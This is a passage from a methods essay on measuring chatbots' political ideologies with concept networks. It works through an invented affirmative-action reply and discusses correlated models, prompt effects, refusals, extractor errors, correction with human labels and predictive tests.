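| Actor | One model version with fixed settings | Many model versions, grouped by developer and base model |
| Text | One reply, similar in length and type to the human texts | One reply to a prompt that every system receives |
| Time period | One reply, with human links recalculated to match | One reply, with each new release as a separate actor |

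No chatbot is an established follower of intersectionality or colour-blindness, so researchers would have no obvious systems to pin. They could fine-tune some to be followers, much as Wachter and colleagues made liberal and conservative models to check their scale, but the network would then partly reflect the fine-tuning texts. Without pinned systems, researchers would have to interpret whatever groups of concepts the network model produced.

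The list of concepts would also have to be more open. A codebook built from human tweets about race can reveal new combinations of its 112 ideas, but not an idea missing from it. Joseph and colleagues mention several open-ended methods, including the one Huang and colleagues used to list Claude's values. With an open list, researchers can find new ideas, but the labels are harder to check and compare.

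### An invented reply on affirmative action

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about affirmative action, and it replies:

"Racism is built into American housing, schools and courts. Past policies and present conditions explain today's racial gaps, and the wealth gap still follows the redlining maps of the 1930s. But the same rules should apply to every applicant. Racial preferences are themselves discrimination. Universities should end them and help students from poor families instead."

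A left–right test that scores only the policy answer would count this as conservative, or +1. A test that also scores the explanation of racial inequality would count one conservative and one liberal answer, for an average of 0. The codebook gives a fuller description:

| Level | Concept | Ideology in the codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Equality, meaning the same rules for everyone | Colour-blindness |
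| Attitude | Opposition to affirmative action | Colour-blindness, white supremacy |
| Attitude | Approval of need-based policies as substitutes for race-based ones | Colour-blindness |
| Belief | Racism is part of the structure of American institutions | Intersectionality |
| Belief | Past policies and present structural conditions produce racial disparities | Intersectionality |
| Belief | Race-conscious policies are a form of racial discrimination | Colour-blindness, white supremacy |
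| Rationalization | The racial wealth gap today matches the redlining maps | Intersectionality |

In a model with only colour-blindness and intersectionality, four of the seven concepts are colour-blind and three are intersectional. To turn this into memberships, assume that η is 1.5 for a concept in its own ideology and 0 in the other. Assume also that the two lists of concepts are equally common in the human texts and that none of the system's speech is non-ideological. If all its replies had the same mix as this one, the best-fitting colour-blind membership θ would satisfy

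e^(1.5θ) / e^(1.5(1 − θ)) = 4/3.

The solution is about 0.60, which leaves about 0.40 for intersectionality. These memberships show that the output combines two ideologies, which a left–right score of 0 would hide, and the list of concepts shows what the combination consists of.

But memberships don't show whether the system combines the two sets of ideas or alternates between them. A chatbot that wrote purely colour-blind replies to some prompts and purely intersectional ones to others could also get 0.60 and 0.40. The links between ideas within replies would distinguish the two systems, because only the one that combines the ideas would express both a belief in structural racism and opposition to racial preferences in the same reply.

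### Holding an idea and reporting it

Suppose the chatbot writes a neutral summary instead. It says that supporters of affirmative action see racism as part of American institutions, blame past policies and present conditions for racial gaps, and point to the redlining maps. It adds that opponents want the same rules for everyone, regard racial preferences as discrimination, and would rather end them and help poor students. The summary contains all seven concepts, although the chatbot hasn't endorsed any of them.

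| | Reply with an opinion | Neutral summary |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts present | 7 | 7 |
| Memberships if every concept present counts | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.60 and 0.40 |
| Concepts held | 7 | 0 |
| Memberships if only held concepts count | 0.60 and 0.40 | No evidence for either |

An extractor that only looked for ideas would give both replies the same result. Joseph and colleagues' labels ("author" or "other", and "support" or "reject") avoid this if the extractor applies them correctly. Doing so is harder with chatbots than with tweets, because chatbots often write sentences such as "many researchers argue that racism is structural", which could either report other people's views or cautiously endorse them.

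Researchers who count only held ideas would also miss selective summaries. A chatbot could report six arguments for affirmative action and one against without endorsing any of them. Researchers should keep a separate count of reported ideas, which would show this imbalance and let them distinguish a balanced summary from a refusal.

The extraction prompt needs another change for long replies. It includes the line "most texts engage a handful at most", which suits tweets but could make the extractor overlook ideas in an essay that expresses twenty.

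### Too few independent respondents

A thousand replies from one chatbot still come from one respondent, so they can show precisely how often it expresses an idea, but not which ideas go together across chatbots. Asking it to play a thousand different people wouldn't help, because each simulated person's opinions are too consistent with one another. Links between ideas within replies are better evidence because they concern a single system, which partly avoids the objection that correlations across people reveal little about any one person.

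Adding more systems helps less than it seems to. Many models learn from much the same web pages, and some are fine-tuned versions of others or learn from their outputs. If this gives every pair of systems a correlation of ρ, then n systems provide about as much information about an average as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 50 systems and a ρ of 0.5, that is only about two. Even with a ρ of 0.1, it is between eight and nine. Thousands of extra prompts wouldn't solve this, so researchers should treat related models as a family and calculate uncertainty from differences between families.

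Response patterns shared by systems can also create false links. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 psychological questionnaires and found that one component explained 47.1 per cent of the variation in their scores. It partly reflected how readily models endorse statements about subjective and bodily experience. A similar pattern could affect a political network. Models that readily endorse statements about feelings might endorse both "I worry about the climate" and "I feel proud of my country", while other models reject both. The network would then link worry and pride even if the two were otherwise unrelated.

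A network that fits the data well doesn't rule out a common cause. *Inverse generalised spin models of answers to questionnaires* (2026) notes that networks can recover meaningful structure even when a common cause produced the data. Fine-tuning a model on one belief and measuring its other attitudes would test more directly whether they are linked.

### Ideas that the prompt brings together

A user's prompt can also create links. Suppose that 500 of a test's 1,000 prompts concern race and the rest concern unrelated subjects. Of the replies to the race prompts, 200 contain concept u, 150 contain concept v, and 60 contain both. Neither concept appears in the other replies. Across all 1,000 replies, we would expect only 30 to contain both by chance, so the concepts seem to be linked. But among the race replies alone, we would expect 200 × 150 / 500 = 60, which matches the observed number, so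 the apparent link comes entirely from the choice of prompts.

Researchers should therefore calculate the expected count separately for each prompt or topic. If they learn new networks from systems that all received the same prompts, the model's layer of shared links should absorb part of the prompts' effect, because it captures connections that every actor makes. If they use human networks, that layer can't correct for the prompts, because it comes from people who chose their own subjects.

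A prompt's wording also affects a model's answers within a topic. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) measured how prompting models with moral values changed their political positions. Care and fairness moved models towards the libertarian left, and authority and purity moved them towards the authoritarian right, as research on people would suggest. But the size and consistency of the shifts varied considerably with the value and the perspective in the prompt. A link between fairness and a policy should count as part of a system's default network only if it also appears when the prompt doesn't mention fairness.

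### Refusals

If a chatbot refuses every kind of question equally often, its refusals reduce the amount of evidence. Uneven refusals can also change its apparent ideology. Suppose the chatbot in the invented example explains the causes of racial inequality but declines to discuss what universities should do. Its remaining three concepts are all intersectional, so its best-fitting intersectional membership rises from 0.40 to 1, and it looks more ideological because it answers fewer questions.

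Wachter and colleagues' approach of modelling refusals separately would help because it can identify the questions that a system tends to avoid. Researchers can then treat the system's attitudes on those questions as unknown rather than assume it has none. Balanced answers need separate treatment because they do answer the question. *Inverse generalised spin models of answers to questionnaires* describes an extension of a common network model that allows a node to be neutral as well as positive or negative. This would suit balanced answers, but a refusal shouldn't count as neutral.

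### Errors of the extractor

The extractor is also a language model, so its own leanings and errors can affect the measurement. Halterman and Katherine Keith tested small open models on three political science codebooks. They scored the models with F1, which has a maximum of 1 and falls when a model misses correct labels or gives wrong ones.

| Codebook | Categories | Best F1 without training | Best F1 after training on human labels |
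|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 8 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 12 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Party manifestos | 142 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

The manifesto codebook, the closest in size to the race codebook, produced by far the worst results. Newer and larger models should do better. The tested models changed their labels when the categories were reordered, and their performance fell when the researchers swapped the categories' names but kept the definitions in place, so they were relying partly on the names. In the race codebook, "equality" means the same rules for everyone. An extractor that relied on the name could assign this colour-blind value to someone who uses "equality" to argue for affirmative action.

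Language models do better at estimating broad positions. Benoit (2025) reports that average estimates from several models correlated highly with country specialists' ratings of parties on six issues. *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* (2026) mentions decentralisation as an exception, because parties avoid stating unpopular positions on it in their manifestos. But an average over a long manifesto can be accurate even when many individual labels are wrong. Labelling errors affect a network more because each link depends on two specific labels.

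The evidence on texts written by AI systems is more modest. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three people and three model judges rated the political lean of 100 AI replies, and the people's average ratings had a correlation of 0.626 with the models'. The researchers chose the replies on which the model judges disagreed most, so agreement on typical replies may be higher. But the judges only had to place each reply on a left–right scale, which is much easier than choosing among 112 concepts.

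Some extraction errors could produce the structure that researchers hope to find. Ma and Powell showed that GPT-4o has learned which human attitudes go together. An extractor with similar knowledge might label a reply as supporting affirmative action because it describes racism as structural, even if the reply opposes affirmative action. The resulting network would reflect the associations the extractor had learned. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) found a related problem with news articles. Models usually agreed with people on the direction of the relationship between an article's sentiment about a partisan topic and its perceived ideology, but they exaggerated its strength. Training on human labels reduced the exaggeration.

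The extractor's own political leaning could also matter. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), models agreed more about which content was harmful when they played people with similar ideologies than when they played people with different ones, and the difference was greater in larger models. An extractor isn't normally given a political persona, so a default leaning may have a smaller effect. Kotte found that small models tended to label opposition to abortion as neutral, and this persisted under all four prompting styles in the study. An extractor with this tendency could make an opinionated chatbot look balanced.

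### Correcting the labels

Human labels can correct some of these errors. Suppose an extractor finds a belief in 300 of 1,000 replies. People then check 100 of the 1,000 replies, chosen at random. The extractor found the belief in 30 of these, but people find it in only 22. The extractor's estimate of 30 per cent is therefore about 8 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 22 per cent.

Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, make this more efficient by having people check more of the labels that the model is unsure about. For an average, their estimate is

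average of [λM + (H − λM) × c/p].

M is the model's label and H is the human one. The variable c is 1 if a person checked the text and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability that the method would select the text for checking. A checked text that had a 5 per cent chance of selection therefore represents 20 texts. λ controls how much the estimate relies on the model's labels, and falls towards zero if they are useless.

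One test of the method used 2,300 news headlines about global warming to examine whether headlines with words such as "expert" or "proven" were more likely to agree that warming is a serious concern. According to the human labels, they were less likely to agree. GPT-4o's labels alone gave the opposite result, even though it agreed with people more on this task than on the others in the study (a Cohen's kappa of 0.57). With 500 human labels, the corrected estimate was about as precise as one from 1,010 human labels alone, and its margins of error were reliable.

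This is good evidence that a modest number of human labels can correct an estimate of how often a concept appears. Estimating the links between concepts would take many more labels. If two unrelated concepts each appear in 5 per cent of replies, only two or three replies in 1,000 will contain both, so even a large human-labelled sample would provide little evidence about that pair. The method also assumes that the texts are independent of one another, which isn't the case when many of them are replies to the same prompt.

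Baumann and colleagues are more pessimistic about corrections, which in their tests reduced false findings but increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. They also found that researchers could produce a false positive for 94.4 per cent of the hypotheses with no true effect by choosing among models and a few paraphrased prompts. A study of AI ideology should therefore fix its extractor, prompts and codebook before looking at the results, and repeat the analysis with an extractor from another developer.

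### Human ideologies as templates

Even with perfect labels, the result could be misleading if human ideologies are a poor fit for an AI system's views. The model can describe political speech only as a mixture of the ideologies it includes. The invented chatbot gets 0.60 and 0.40, but its view could be a coherent one of its own: past discrimination made many Black families poor, so universities should help poor families. Calling this a mixture of colour-blindness and intersectionality may describe its parts accurately, but it leaves out the single view they form.

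Plisiecki and colleagues found that the main difference between models on human questionnaires wasn't a trait the questionnaires were designed to measure, so this is a practical concern. Researchers could check the templates by comparing how well human networks predict new texts from AI systems with how well they predict new texts from people outside the original sample. If the predictions were much worse for AI systems, the memberships would describe those systems poorly. Learning new networks from AI systems would avoid this problem, but only if there were enough independent systems to learn from.

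### A fair test against simpler scores

To justify its extra parts, the network should predict stances on issues it was not fitted to better than both a left–right score and a plain list of issue scores, like the one Aldahoul and colleagues calculated. The list is harder to outperform than the left–right score because it already separates a chatbot's stance on guns from its stance on abortion.

Researchers would collect replies on perhaps 40 issues from many systems and hide some of the issues for each system. They would predict the hidden stances using three methods:

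- a left–right score, calculated from the system's visible stances
- a list of its scores on the visible issues, with a statistical model that learns which ones predict the hidden issue
- the network, using the values, attitudes, beliefs and rationalizations in its visible replies

All three methods could learn how issues are related from the same human writers or other systems, but none could use the tested system's replies on the hidden issue. Malone and colleagues used a similar set-up to predict people's stances.

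Researchers can score each prediction by its squared error, (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability that the system supports a policy, and y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a chatbot opposes affirmative action but is liberal on most other issues. If the left–right score gives a probability of 0.8 that the chatbot supports the policy, the error is 0.64. If the issue scores give 0.6 and the network gives 0.3, their errors are 0.36 and 0.09. The network has the smallest error in this case, and researchers would then compare the average errors over many systems and issues.

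The visible replies must not include concepts that almost state the chatbot's position on the hidden issue. For example, the belief that race-conscious policies are discrimination almost reveals a stance on affirmative action, so including it would make the network's test too easy. Researchers should remove such concepts, even if they appear in replies about another subject. They could keep the belief that the same rules should apply to everyone, since the network is partly meant to predict attitudes from broader values.

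The simpler scores should also come from the same replies as the network, because scores depend on the response format. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) describes evidence that survey answers can become statistically random after correcting for the position of the options. If the issue scores came from multiple-choice questions and the network from essays, the network might perform better only because essays are better evidence.

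A fourth method would use the same list of concepts as the network, but without the links between them, to show whether any advantage comes from the links. If it predicted just as well as the network, any advantage would come from the values and beliefs rather than the links.

Most systems lean the same way on many issues, so guessing the most common stance on each issue could also beat all these methods. The test should include that guess as a baseline and concentrate on issues that divide the systems, such as abortion. It should also hold out whole families of models, because it is easy to predict one version of a model from another that is nearly identical. With eight unrelated families, the result would be fairly convincing only if the network beat both simpler scores in all eight. If the network were no better than the stronger of the two scores, it would have only a 1 in 256 chance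 of beating that score in every family.
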